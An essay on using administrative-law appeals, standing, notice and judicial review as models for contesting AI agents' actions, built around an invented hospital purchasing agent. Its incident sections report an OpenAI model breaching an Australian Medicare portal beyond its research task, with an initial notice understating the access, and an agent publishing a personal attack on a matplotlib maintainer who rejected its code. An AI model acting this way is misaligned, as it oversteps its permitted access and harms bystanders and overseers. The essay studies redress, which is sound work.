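# Appeals and judicial review as a model for contesting and reversing the actions of AI agents

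## What are appeals and judicial review, and why compare AI agents with public agencies?

Appeals and judicial review are the two main legal ways to contest a public body's decision, such as refusing a visa or withdrawing a pension. In an appeal, someone with the power to replace the decision reconsiders it on its merits. In judicial review, a court examines whether the public body acted lawfully and followed a proper procedure, usually without remaking the decision. Legislatures and courts developed both for decisions by officials, who use authority delegated by a legislature on people with no say in the matter.

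AI agents put people in a similar position. An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that uses tools to take actions, such as sending messages, making payments or changing records. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for. An affected party is anyone whose interests the agent's actions affect, whether or not they instructed it. A principal who dislikes what an agent has done can give it new instructions or switch it off. Other affected parties usually can't do either, and have to persuade the principal, or someone with authority over the principal, to put things right.

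### An invented example

In an invented case, a hospital uses an AI agent to handle its purchasing. The agent comes across a notice that a medical supplies firm has failed a safety check, and mistakenly attaches it to a company with a very similar name, which sells the hospital surgical gloves and has not failed a check. The agent then (A) suspends the glove supplier from the hospital's register of approved suppliers, (B) pays a deposit to a replacement, and (C) emails forty other hospitals that the glove supplier failed a safety check.

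The hospital is the principal. The glove supplier, the replacement firm and the forty hospitals are all affected parties. The glove supplier has the most to lose, but the replacement firm has taken an order that may fall through, and the forty hospitals may now drop a sound supplier. If a clerk in a government office had made the same mistake, the glove supplier would probably have had somewhere to complain.

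### The ladder of review

People usually contest a public decision in stages, with the cheaper stages first. Lawpath's *How to Appeal an Administrative Decision* describes a typical arrangement in Australian social security law. Someone who loses a benefit first asks the department to reconsider, and a superior or a specialist appeals officer reviews the case. If that fails, the person can go to an independent tribunal (Lawpath names the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which the Administrative Review Tribunal has since replaced). The last stage is a court, which is often slower and more expensive than the earlier stages.

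The first two stages are appeals on the merits, which Australian lawyers call merits review. Suppose an officer refuses a disability payment because she thinks the applicant can work. The tribunal can read the medical evidence, disagree with her and grant the payment. According to the Parliamentary Education Office's *What is judicial review of a government action?*, a court on judicial review instead asks whether the government had the power to make the decision, whether it acted fairly and without bias, and whether it considered all the relevant information. If the officer never opened the medical report, the court can overturn the refusal and order a new decision. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Judicial review*, an official guide for England and Wales, warns claimants that the public body may then be able to make the same decision again if it does so lawfully.

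The legal scholar Peter Cane argues in *Merits Review and Judicial Review* that the differences between the two are less stark than lawyers tend to claim, and even suggests that merits review is judicial review in disguise. The glove supplier, though, cares most about the remedy. It wants someone to decide that it never failed a safety check and to lift the suspension. A ruling that the agent should have compared company registration numbers would, on its own, only send the question back to the hospital.

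Legislatures create rights of appeal on the merits by statute, often for one type of decision at a time. The Administrative Review Council's *What decisions should be subject to merit review?* (1999) sets out Australian guidelines that officials have often used to work out whether the tribunal should have jurisdiction over a new kind of decision.

### Why legislatures grant appeals

The obvious reason to grant an appeal is to protect the person whom a bad decision hurts. There is a second reason, which has more to do with the legislature's own interests. When the US Senate Judiciary Committee reported on the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 (APA), the statute that sets the basic operating rules for federal agencies, it gave the act two aims: fairness in administration, and making sure that agencies carried out the policy Congress had declared. McNollgast (1999), in *The Political Origins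 of the Administrative Procedure Act*, argues that the second aim explains why the act passed when it did. (McNollgast is a joint pen name of Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast.)

In outline, Congress had passed an earlier bill to restrain the agencies, the Walter–Logan bill, but President Roosevelt vetoed it. Supporters of his New Deal programmes did not want to give unfriendly judges a way to obstruct the agencies that ran them. By 1946 Roosevelt was dead, his supporters expected to lose the presidency, and thirteen years of Democratic control had changed the judiciary. Court review now looked to them like a way to hold agencies to New Deal policy under a future Republican president. McNollgast argues that fairness can't explain the timing, but doesn't claim it was a pretext.

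These legislators feared what the literature calls drift. Agency drift happens when an agency adopts policies that depart from the agreement behind its statute. Political drift happens when a later president or a powerful committee pulls the agency away from that agreement. Either is hard to correct afterwards, because a new statute normally needs the House, the Senate and the president to agree, so an agency can keep its policy if it pleases any one of them. This favors an agency that acts in secret and presents a finished policy.

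### Police patrols and fire alarms

A legislature can correct an agency's actions only if it knows about them. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) distinguishes two ways for legislators to find out. In "police patrol" oversight, they look for problems themselves. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare list the usual methods as reading documents, commissioning scientific studies, observing in the field and holding hearings. In "fire alarm" oversight, legislators set up a system that lets citizens and interest groups monitor the agency, and then wait for complaints.

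Legislators have good reasons to prefer alarms to patrols. McCubbins points out in *Abdication or Delegation?* that alarms save time, that a complaint shows the problem matters to some constituent, and that the legislator who fixes it can take the credit. A patrol may find a problem that no voter cares about. A right of appeal works as one of these alarms. The person who complains may get the decision changed, and the legislature learns something about its agency from the complaint.

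Epstein and O'Halloran (1999), in *The Nondelegation Doctrine and the Separation of Powers*, conclude from this literature that an alarm may stay silent either because the threat of it keeps officials from ever stepping out of line or because it is broken. An absence of complaints is therefore consistent with both perfect control and no control at all. Likewise, a company can't show that its AI agents treat outsiders well just by pointing out that few outsiders have complained.

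It also matters who can raise the alarm. Seifter (2018) found that US state agencies frequently lack the outside scrutiny that commentators praise at the federal level. State agencies are generally less transparent, watchdog groups follow them less closely, and the state-level press that might report on them is shrinking. A system of alarms designed for federal agencies may do little for a state agency that nobody is watching. A single hospital's purchasing software presumably has even fewer watchers, apart from the firms it deals with.

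Those who do complain may not be honest. Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability*, describe three ways a legislator can learn what an official has done. The legislator can monitor the official directly, but this takes time and reduces the efficiency that delegation was meant to bring. The legislator can rely on the official's own report, but the official, who knows the most, may not want to share that knowledge. Listening to an informed third party takes the legislator little effort, but the third party may misrepresent the facts to serve its own interests.

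All three are available to the hospital. Its staff could read the agent's logs, but that takes hours and uses up much of the labour the agent saved. They could ask the agent for a summary, but it would probably repeat the mistake, since nothing in the agent's records shows that the notice belongs to another firm. They could also listen to the glove supplier, which would deny failing a safety check whether or not it had failed one. The supplier's complaint is still the most useful of the three, because it brings in a fact that the agent lacked and the hospital can verify.

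### Procedures as a means of control

Complaints reach legislators after something has gone wrong, but rules about how an agency must decide can take effect earlier. In *Administrative Procedures as Instruments of Political Control*, McCubbins, Noll and Weingast (1987) treated the control of agencies as a principal-agent problem, with elected officials as the principal and the agency as the agent. They argued that procedures are one tool for managing this problem.

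McCubbins later explained how this works under the APA. An agency has to announce that it is considering an issue well before it decides, so it can't surprise Congress with a finished policy. It has to invite comments, which reveal who cares about the issue and how much. The proceedings are public, which makes secret deals harder. Each stage, from the first notice to the final record, gives politicians a chance to object and interested groups the information they need to sound an alarm. Courts then enforce the procedures, so Congress doesn't have to monitor agencies itself. As McNollgast describes it, the prospect of a court case can lead an agency to drop a decision it could in principle defend, because the defence would cost too much.

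Procedures can also favour one side, which these authors call stacking the deck. McCubbins's main example is the burden of proof. US law requires a drug company to prove that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it. For industrial chemicals, the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 instead required the Environmental Protection Agency to prove that a chemical was hazardous before regulating it. McCubbins reported in 1999 that few new drugs reached the US market compared with other countries, and that the agency had regulated almost none of the roughly 50,000 chemicals under its authority. Rules for appealing an AI agent's action would also have to assign the burden of proof. If the glove supplier has to prove that it passed every safety check, it could lose because it lacks the paperwork. If the hospital has to produce the failed check, the suspension will be overturned as soon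 as someone reads the name on the notice.

How well procedures steer agencies is an open question. *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy* tested the theory on a reform of the fees that Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people, pays to physicians. The theory predicts that the agency would listen most to the physicians whom the reform was meant to benefit, but it was more responsive to those who expected their fees to fall. This is evidence against the claim that every procedure serves the groups the legislature wants to help. It is much less evidence about appeals in individual cases, because the study looked at public comments on a proposed rule. Epstein and O'Halloran argue more modestly that procedures reduce the problem of overseeing better-informed officials but never remove it. They include an appeals procedure among the fourteen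 constraints in their measure of how much discretion a statute leaves.

### Where the comparison holds

McCubbins names three conditions under which delegation goes wrong: the agent can act without first getting consent, its interests conflict with the principal's, and the principal has no effective check. The first plainly describes the purchasing agent, which acted before anyone at the hospital had looked. The third describes it fairly well, since the hospital had no reason to think it should reverse the suspension, though it could have done so at any moment.

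*(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (2025) draws the parallel for a different task, handing parts of AI governance over to AI systems. It identifies two problems that administrative law and AI governance share: the agent has information that its overseer lacks, and their goals may differ. It adds that courts often can't judge the substance of an agency's decision, and that procedural requirements partly make up for this. That seems to carry over well to AI agents, since someone at the hospital can ask which document the model relied on, and whose name was on it, without understanding the model's inner workings. The paper also observes that the people affected by a decision often have local knowledge that the decision-maker lacks, such as the glove supplier's knowledge of its own safety record.

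McCubbins's second condition fits the example less well, because nothing suggests that the agent was pursuing an aim of its own. It made a mistake about a name, and the hospital would have wanted the mistake corrected as much as anyone. Theories of drift are about agents whose aims differ from those of the people they act for, so the case for an appeal against ordinary errors like this one has to rest more on protecting the affected party.

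### Where it strains

Most AI agents that act on outsiders will probably work for private firms, which public law mostly doesn't cover. Judicial review in England applies to bodies that exercise a public function. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Judicial review* explains that this can include a private company if government has contracted out such a function to it, but a private hospital's choice of glove supplier would be hard to include. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* makes a similar division for the United States. The Constitution's Due Process Clause requires contestability across a wide range of government decisions, meaning that a person can learn the reason for a decision and challenge it. Private firms must obey whatever existing law covers their sector, but the article's recommendations are only guidance for them. *Contestability*, guidance from Australia's Digital Transformation Agency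 that applies only to public agencies, tells them to preserve both merits review and judicial review when AI has materially influenced an action.

No general statute equivalent to the APA gives an affected party the right to have a private AI agent's action reviewed. The politics also differ. A legislator responds to a fire alarm because the person who raises it is a constituent, whereas the glove supplier has no vote at the hospital. The hospital has its own reasons to care about actions A and B, because it lost a good supplier and a deposit. But the damage from the forty emails falls mostly on someone else, so the hospital has the least incentive to respond to it.

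Speed is a separate problem. The APA's procedures rely on an interval between announcing a decision and making it, during which people can object. The purchasing agent could finish all three actions before the supplier reads any notice of them, and the supplier may not be sent one. McCubbins treats presenting others with a finished act as an advantage that agencies occasionally have, but an AI agent would normally have it unless someone builds in a delay.

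The volume of decisions makes this worse. *The Administrative State and Artificial Intelligence* (Haim, 2024) argues that judicial review is too sporadic to hold government algorithms to account, and that a focus on individual errors misses systemic faults. If the purchasing agent matches firms by name alone, it will make the same mistake with other suppliers, and so may every other hospital that uses the same software. One supplier's appeal clears only that supplier. The Lawfare article argues, more optimistically, that a challenge to a single decision can bring a systemic error to light. Both can be right, depending on whether the person who handles the complaint only corrects the register or also asks how the wrong firm got onto it and tells whoever maintains the software.

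On McCubbins's account, much of the power of fire alarms comes from deterrence. Officials avoid going too far because they know they could lose their programmes or their careers. A purchasing agent has no career to lose, and a successful appeal will change its later behaviour only if someone changes its instructions, its tools or the underlying model. Appeals therefore have to put pressure on the hospital and the company that supplies the agent.

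## Who could challenge an agent's action, and how would they find out about it?

Standing is the legal term for the right to bring a challenge. A complaint about a hospital, for example, puts pressure on it only if the hospital, or someone with power over it, has to listen to the person complaining. If courts gave standing to everyone with a grievance, they would let in rivals and cranks, but if they gave it only to the person named in a decision, nobody could challenge some unlawful acts. AI agents add an earlier problem, because people can't use their standing if they don't know that an agent has acted.

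### Two tests of standing

In the United States, section 702 of the Administrative Procedure Act grants judicial review to a person "adversely affected or aggrieved" by an agency's action within the meaning of a relevant statute. Courts also interpret the Constitution as requiring claimants to show a concrete injury of their own, that the agency's action caused it, and that a ruling in their favour would probably repair it. Their interest must also fall, at least arguably, within the "zone of interests" that the statute protects or regulates. The Supreme Court introduced the zone-of-interests requirement in *Association of Data Processing Service Organizations v. Camp* (1970), in which firms that sold data processing services challenged a regulator's decision to let banks sell them too. The Court let the firms sue even though the only harm they faced was lost business.

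*TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) shows how the requirement of a concrete injury applies to an error much like the purchasing agent's. TransUnion, a credit reporting company, compared people's first and last names with a US Treasury list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other criminals, and put an alert on the file of anyone whose name matched. A class of 8,185 people sued. The Supreme Court held that 1,853 of them could claim damages for the misleading reports TransUnion had sent to businesses. The other 6,332 could not, because TransUnion had not sent their alerts to anyone. By this reasoning, the glove supplier has a concrete injury as soon as the agent sends the first of its forty emails. A firm would probably have no concrete injury if the agent had wrongly flagged it in the hospital's database but had not told anyone or acted on the flag.

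The English test is looser. Under section 31(3) of the Senior Courts Act 1981, a court can give permission for judicial review only if the applicant has "a sufficient interest" in the matter. The House of Lords applied this test when a federation of small businesses objected to a tax amnesty for casual workers on Fleet Street newspapers. It ruled against the federation, but held that judges should usually weigh the claimant's interest together with the merits of the claim, so a serious illegality can make up for a weak personal connection. In 1994 the World Development Movement, a campaign group, successfully challenged British aid for the Pergau dam in Malaysia. The court accepted its standing partly because nobody else was likely to bring the case.

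An American court would ask the glove supplier how the hospital's action had harmed it. An English court would also consider how bad the hospital's conduct was and whether anyone better placed could challenge it. Neither court would normally review a private hospital's purchasing, so both tests are only models for a rule that someone would have to write.

### Users, counterparties, bystanders and everyone else

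Users need standing least, because they can usually change the agent's instructions. But a hospital buyer may have to work with an agent that the finance department chose and that she can't reconfigure. If it cancels her orders, she is in much the same position as an outsider.

Counterparties are the people and firms that deal with the principal, directly or through the agent. The glove supplier and the replacement firm are counterparties, and each would easily pass either test.

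Bystanders are affected by the action even though they have no dealings with the principal. The forty hospitals have a good case for a correction, though each has suffered little so far. It is less clear whether their patients could bring a challenge. If one of the forty drops the glove supplier, runs short of gloves and postpones an operation, the patient has a real injury, but an American court might well find that that hospital's own choices broke the chain of causation.

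The hardest cases are harms that many people share in small amounts. Suppose several hundred hospitals use the same faulty name-matching software. Suppliers with common names lose a little trade at each hospital, and buyers pay slightly more because fewer firms compete. Nobody loses enough to make complaining worthwhile. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) analysed 43 cases in which people made specific demands of those responsible for an AI system. Affected individuals usually brought the challenge when the harm was tangible and clearly theirs. When it was diffuse or hard to attribute, public-interest groups often acted for them by coordinating related cases, filing class actions or going to regulators. The study selected well-documented disputes, so it can't be used to estimate how many diffuse harms nobody contested.

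Groups of this kind need money and expertise as well as standing. Keller (2022), in *Proactive Contestation of AI Decision-making*, notes that European law supports representative actions in principle, but that the requirements for proving harm and standing can make them ineffective in practice. Keller adds that litigation is poorly suited to AI systems that cause large total harm but limited and varied harm to each individual.

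A reasonable rule for agents would borrow from both countries. Anyone named in an action, or sent something by the agent, would have standing without proving a loss. Others would have to show that the action had some concrete effect on them. If no individual is likely to challenge a pattern of actions, an association could do so, as the World Development Movement could challenge the dam. The glove supplier would qualify under the first provision, and a federation of small medical suppliers under the last.

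### The risk of harassment by competitors

With every purchase, some other firm loses a sale. If each of those firms could demand a review, a rival glove maker could challenge every order the hospital placed elsewhere, using a language model to write the complaints at very little cost. The hospital might respond by ignoring all complaints, including the valid ones.

This objection is serious, but excluding competitors altogether would be a mistake. The glove supplier itself competes with the firm that replaced it. Rivals also notice things that others don't. In *FCC v. Sanders Brothers Radio Station* (1940), the Supreme Court let a radio station appeal against a licence for a competitor, even though the statute did not protect stations from competition. The Court reasoned that a firm facing financial injury might be the only one with enough motive to bring the regulator's legal errors to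 a court's attention.

Courts and agencies use several filters to limit challenges. The zone-of-interests test excludes some claimants whose only aim is to burden others. In 1988 a US federal appeals court refused standing to an association of waste treatment companies that wanted stricter environmental rules, because its members stood to gain customers from them. The US Government Accountability Office hears protests against federal contract awards only from actual or prospective bidders with a direct economic interest in the award, and most protests must be filed within ten days of the firm learning the grounds for them. In England a judge first reads the papers and refuses permission if the claim is unarguable, and a losing claimant usually pays a large part of the other side's legal costs.

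The filter that would carry over best is probably Article 23 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which already applies to private companies. It requires online platforms to suspend, after a warning, the handling of complaints from anyone who frequently submits manifestly unfounded ones, so a first complaint carries no penalty. A filing fee would also deter the rival glove maker, but it would deter a small supplier with a sound case just as much. Under any of these filters, the hospital would still have to read a complaint once, and it has to accept that work if it lets an agent act on outsiders.

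### Notice comes first

*Toward empowering AI governance with redress mechanisms* (Pi and Proctor, 2025) divides seeking redress into four steps: starting the process, choosing where to complain, collecting evidence, and receiving and responding to a decision. To start, a person has to identify the AI system involved and understand what harm it did. This is often difficult because organisations aren't open about their use of AI and the harm may take time to appear.

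Public agencies solve much of this problem by sending a letter. A claimant who is refused a benefit normally receives one that states the decision, the reasons and the deadline for an appeal. An AI agent sends no such letter unless someone has built it to do so. The glove supplier might notice after some weeks that the hospital had stopped ordering, and assume it was a quiet month. It would have no reason to suspect that forty other hospitals had received an email about the company.

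Notice failed in two incidents from 2026. In one, the affected party didn't know for months that anything had happened. In the other, the affected party knew at once but couldn't find out who was responsible.

### The Medicare portal

An experimental model that OpenAI was running internally got into an Australian government website. Its task was to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, according to Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026). Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives a timeline from documents tabled in the Australian parliament, which put the breach at around 4 or 5 a.m. on 19 June 2026, Australian time. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then tried the Medicare Statistics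 Reporting Service, a portal run by Services Australia, which is responsible for the public health insurance scheme. Through the portal's public reporting interface, it got the server to carry out its instructions and read files that were not public.

OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, 54 days later. The team found the activity while reviewing old training and evaluation runs after a separate incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face. It then waited another 29 days before emailing Services Australia's address for public tip-offs at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September. Staff saw the email on the afternoon of 11 September, confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The office of the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, heard on 19 September, and he made the breach public on 24 September.

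Services Australia had not detected the intrusion. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes Albanese's complaint that there was no notification until 10 September, and reports that the investigation would also examine why government systems had missed the breach. The agency therefore could not object to an intrusion on its own server for 83 days. In England, a claim for judicial review must be filed promptly, and at the latest within three months of the grounds first arising, though a judge can extend the time. A similar limit would have left Services Australia about nine days from when the email arrived, and it spent five of them confirming that the email was right.

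The content of the notice was also a problem. OpenAI's email said its review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, and a briefing for the responsible minister on 18 September repeated this. But Anews reports that, in OpenAI's later account, the model had accessed credentials, internal files and aggregate statistics. OpenAI continued to say that it had found no evidence of access to individual patient records. Whatever explains the difference, an affected party that relied on the first notice would have misjudged what it needed to fix. Whoever sends a notice should have to correct it when they learn more.

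In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the unauthorised access and conceded that it should have responded better. Its review had by then identified activity at four Australian organisations. All four were bystanders that had given OpenAI no instructions and had no reason to expect activity from its model.

### The matplotlib maintainer

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026, a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun proposed a small performance improvement to the library. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Willison, 2026) describes the account as an AI agent running on OpenClaw, software that lets people set up their own agents. Shambaugh closed the proposal because the task was open only to human contributors, according to PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected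 an AI agent's code change request*. The agent responded with a link to a blog post it had published, which attacked him by name and accused him of prejudice.

Unlike Services Australia, Shambaugh therefore soon knew what the agent had done and could read every word of its post, but he had no one to complain to. Some days later, he wrote in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the blog series that Willison's note links to, that the agent was still active, that nobody had claimed it, and that there was no way to trace who was behind it. He estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he had seen took the agent's side, mostly where people had read its post and not his. This estimate is his impression rather than a systematic count, but it shows why he couldn't ignore the attack.

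The person who ran the agent eventually came forward anonymously, according to a later post by Shambaugh that Longterm Wiki reproduces. The operator called the agent a social experiment and said it used models from several companies so that no single company could see everything it was doing. The operator did not explain why the agent kept running for six days after the attack appeared. It isn't certain how far the agent acted on its own initiative, and Shambaugh considers both possibilities. This matters less for a right of appeal, because Shambaugh needed someone with the power to take the attack down, whether or not that person had asked the agent to write it.

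The technology site Ars Technica published an article about the dispute that included quotations attributed to Shambaugh that he had never written. After he complained publicly, Ars Technica took the article down and admitted that AI had fabricated the quotations. The mistake was comparable to the agent's, but the remedy came much faster because the article had a named publisher with an editor and a reputation to protect.

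### What a notice should contain

These cases suggest that a notice should at least disclose that an AI agent took the action, give the action an identifier, name an organisation responsible for it, and state a deadline for challenging it.

Disclosing that software took an action tells the recipient what sort of mistake to look for. A supplier that knows software suspended it will think of a mistaken name match sooner than one that suspects a grudge. Some laws already require disclosure, but mostly for people who talk to the AI. Article 50 of the EU AI Act, for example, requires providers to design systems so that people who interact with them directly know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Such a rule might help the staff who receive the hospital's emails, but it would not help the glove supplier the emails are about.

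With the identifier, a complainant can specify which of thousands of actions they are contesting. The hospital can then find the action record, which is the stored account of the action's authority, inputs and effects. Without the identifier, the supplier has to write "you seem to have stopped buying from us" to a general enquiries address and hope that somebody works out why.

The responsible organisation has to be a single named body, because several organisations could plausibly pass the complaint on. The hospital can blame the software vendor, the vendor can blame the company that trained the model, and that company can say it knew nothing about the hospital or the gloves. Pi and colleagues list denying responsibility among the six ways institutions in their cases responded to challenges. It seems fair to name the principal by default, since it chose to use the agent and can usually reverse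 the agent's actions. It also seems fair to let the principal recover its costs from the others.

A deadline for complaints protects the hospital, which can't leave every purchase open to challenge indefinitely. The time limit should run from when the affected party receives the notice, or could reasonably have learned of the action. If it runs from the action itself, an organisation gains by staying silent. The action record has to last at least as long as the right to complain.

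A notice should also give a reason. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, define contestability as giving a person enough information to support a demand that a decision be revoked. They examine explanations that state what would have changed the outcome, such as "a loan would have been approved if income were $5,000 higher", and find that these are often an inefficient way to detect errors in the underlying data. If the glove supplier is told that the hospital suspended it over a failed safety check, it knows immediately that this is false, but if it is told only that its risk score fell below a threshold, it learns nothing that it can dispute.

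No one could send such a notice to everyone an action might affect. The US Supreme Court faced a similar problem in *Mullane v. Central Hanover Bank* (1950), where a bank had used a newspaper advertisement to tell the beneficiaries of a trust about a court proceeding. The Court held that the advertisement was enough for people whose interests or addresses the bank could not reasonably discover, but that the bank had to write to those whose addresses it knew. The purchasing agent has addresses for the glove supplier, the replacement firm and all forty hospitals, so each should get a message. For more remote groups, the hospital could publish a summary of the kinds of action its agent takes and how often.

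### Identifiers and agent infrastructure

Alan Chan, an AI governance researcher, and his co-authors have proposed technical systems that would supply several of these items. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) suggests giving an identifier to each instance of an AI system, such as a single chatbot session, and making information about that instance available to those who deal with it. The identifier belongs to the instance because the same model can run with different instructions, tools and owners. Shambaugh would therefore have learned almost nothing about whom to contact from knowing which model wrote the attack on him.

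*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2025) treats identifiers as one part of agent infrastructure, which it defines as technical systems and shared protocols, external to agents, that mediate how agents interact with their surroundings. One purpose of this infrastructure is to attribute actions to particular agents, users or other actors. An identifier alone may lead only to an anonymous account, so the paper also discusses identity binding, which connects an agent or its actions to a legal identity. Another purpose of the infrastructure is to detect and remedy harmful actions, through tools that include incident reporting.

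The hospital could register its purchasing agent and link the registration to its own legal name. The agent would then attach its identifier and an action number to each of the forty emails. A buyer at another hospital who doubts the claim about the glove supplier could look up the identifier, find a contact at the first hospital and ask for the evidence. The buyer might also forward the email to the glove supplier, which could then quote the identifier and action number in its complaint.

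The idea is limited because the last step depends on the buyer's goodwill. An identifier attached to a message reaches only the message's recipients, who may not include the person it concerns. The hospital would need a separate rule requiring its agent to notify any firm it reports something damaging about.

Publicly identifying every agent's owner would also endanger the privacy of people with good reasons for anonymity, such as someone who uses an agent to research a medical condition. Agent identifiers could instead work like car number plates, which anyone can read but only the registry can match to an owner. The registry reveals the owner's name when someone shows a good reason. This would have helped Shambaugh only if the operator had registered, and a person who sets up anonymous accounts may well not. Platforms would probably have to press operators to register, as GitHub could have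 done by requiring registration before letting agents post.

### What developers document

*When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examines how far public documents about AI agents describe these mechanisms. It covers 63 documents released since 2020, of which 46 are research papers and 17 are other items, including technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks. One coder rated various functions in each document as clearly present, partly described, unclear, absent or not applicable. Contestability counted as clearly present only if the document described a way for a person to challenge an action and obtain a review or a remedy. A feedback form with no documented review did not qualify.

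| Function | Clearly present | Partial | Unclear | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traces of what the agent did | 37 | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| Effects on third parties | 30 | 15 | 18 | 0 |
| Checkpoint before a consequential action | 6 | 40 | 12 | 4 |
| Recovery or rollback | 2 | 38 | 20 | 2 |
| Route to contest an action | 1 | 28 | 31 | 3 |

(Two of the rows add up to 62, because the coder marked one document as not applicable.)

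Nearly half of the documents clearly acknowledge that agents affect people other than their users, but only one clearly describes how such a person could object. That one is a general proposal for contestable AI and doesn't describe a working agent. Traces of an agent's actions exist mostly for developers, who use them to reproduce failures and score performance. Such a log may show that the agent sent an email, but not which instruction authorised it or who can retract it.

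Shi and DiFranzo chose documents that were rich in technical detail, so the sample isn't representative and these figures don't measure how many deployed agents offer an appeal. A company may have a complaints procedure that its engineering papers never mention, and a paper about how well agents use web browsers wouldn't necessarily discuss appeals. No second coder independently checked the judgements, which makes the distinction between "partial" and "unclear" especially uncertain. But the gap between 37 and 1 is too large for a few disputed codes to close, and it appears in both the research papers and the other documents. An undocumented procedure would also be of little use to the glove supplier, which would have no way to find it.

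Shi and DiFranzo do not recommend recording everything, because full logs can expose users' private data and employees' activity. They propose separate views of the same record for different readers. An affected party would see only the action that involved them, the authority the agent claimed for it, the organisation responsible and how to get the action corrected.

### Rights in force now

Several laws already let people contest automated decisions, or at least ask about them. The table compares four that could plausibly apply to AI agents: the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU AI Act, the Digital Services Act, and the Minnesota Consumer Data Privacy Act, which took effect on 31 July 2025.

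| Rule | Who holds the right | Which acts it reaches | What it yields |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22(3) | An individual whose personal data the organisation processes | Solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, where the organisation relies on a contract or explicit consent | Human intervention, a chance to state one's view, and a right to contest the decision |
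| EU AI Act, Article 86 | A person subject to the decision who considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights | Decisions with significant effects that rely on certain high-risk systems, for example in hiring, credit or public benefits | An explanation of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision |
| Digital Services Act, Articles 20 and 21 | Users of an online platform, including companies, and anyone who has reported content to it | The platform's decisions about removing content, suspending accounts or cutting off payments | A free internal complaint that software alone may not decide, then a non-binding ruling from an outside body |
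| Minnesota Consumer Data Privacy Act | A state resident acting in a personal or household capacity | Profiling that feeds into decisions on matters such as credit, housing, insurance or jobs | Reasons, a look at the data, and a fresh decision if the data were wrong |

The glove supplier's claim fails under the GDPR because the supplier is a company and the regulation protects only natural persons. A sole trader selling gloves under her own name would have a stronger claim, because information about her business would also be information about her. She could argue that the suspension was a solely automated decision that significantly affected her. She might also be able to contest the emails. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can count as an automated decision when a lender draws strongly on it. The other hospitals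 might draw just as strongly on an email about a failed safety check. Keller points out, however, that these rights serve the individual data subject. They don't give a trade association a general power to investigate the software.

Article 86 of the AI Act wouldn't help, mainly because the Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't include choosing a glove supplier. It is also doubtful whether anyone can rely on Article 86 before December 2027. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that the amending law postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and, for some systems, 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to the listed uses, to which Article 86 refers, and the later one to AI built into regulated products. Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act, which generally applied from 2 August 2026, but it depends on the postponed rules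 to determine which systems are high-risk. Article 85 lets companies complain to a regulator about breaches of the Act, but confusing two firms with similar names is not in itself a breach.

Companies can use the Digital Services Act, unlike the GDPR, but it doesn't help the glove supplier here because a hospital is not an online platform. If the agent had posted its accusation on a large social network, the supplier could have reported the post, complained if the network left it up, and then gone to a certified dispute body. The supplier has none of these options because the agent used email. The act's provisions on notice are still worth copying. Under Article 17, a platform that removes a user's content must tell the user why, whether it used automated means, and how to seek redress, which covers much of what the supplier needs to know.

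Minnesota's remedy fits the mistake best. Someone who learns that a decision about them used inaccurate data can have the data corrected and the decision reconsidered. But neither the supplier nor the sole trader could use it, because the statute excludes people acting in a commercial capacity.

The only principle that accurately describes the supplier's position has no legal force. As Pi and Proctor note, the UK government's 2023 white paper on AI regulation proposed that "impacted third parties" should, where appropriate, be able to contest a harmful AI decision or outcome. It left regulators to work out how, and their initial guidance contained little on this.

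The supplier would therefore have to rely on older law. It may have a contract that limits when the hospital can suspend it. It may also be able to sue for defamation over the emails, although in England a for-profit company must show that the statement caused, or is likely to cause, serious financial loss. A lawsuit is a slow and expensive way to correct a name. The supplier would first have to find out about the emails, and none of the four laws in the table requires the hospital to tell it.

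## What would a reviewer examine, and by what standard?

Suppose the glove supplier has received a notice and complained in time. The reviewer must decide which act is under review, whether the supplier has complained to the right body, what evidence counts, and how closely to examine the agent's choice. Administrative law has rules for all of this, but most need some adjustment to fit an AI agent.

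### Which acts can someone challenge?

The Administrative Procedure Act lets American courts review "final agency action" if no other adequate court remedy exists. *Bennett v. Spear* (1997) set two conditions for finality. The action must complete the agency's decision-making on the matter, so a tentative view doesn't count. It must also determine someone's rights or obligations, or have legal consequences.

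The U.S. Supreme Court (2016) applied both conditions in *Army Corps of Engineers v. Hawkes*. Three companies wanted to mine peat on land that the Army Corps of Engineers had determined contained federally protected waters. The Corps can advise an owner in a preliminary determination that land may contain such waters, or state definitively in an approved one whether it does. The companies had an approved determination, and the Court held that it was final. The Corps could still revise it in light of new information, but the Court said that this is true of agency decisions in general. The determination had legal consequences because a favourable one would have protected the companies from government enforcement for five years.

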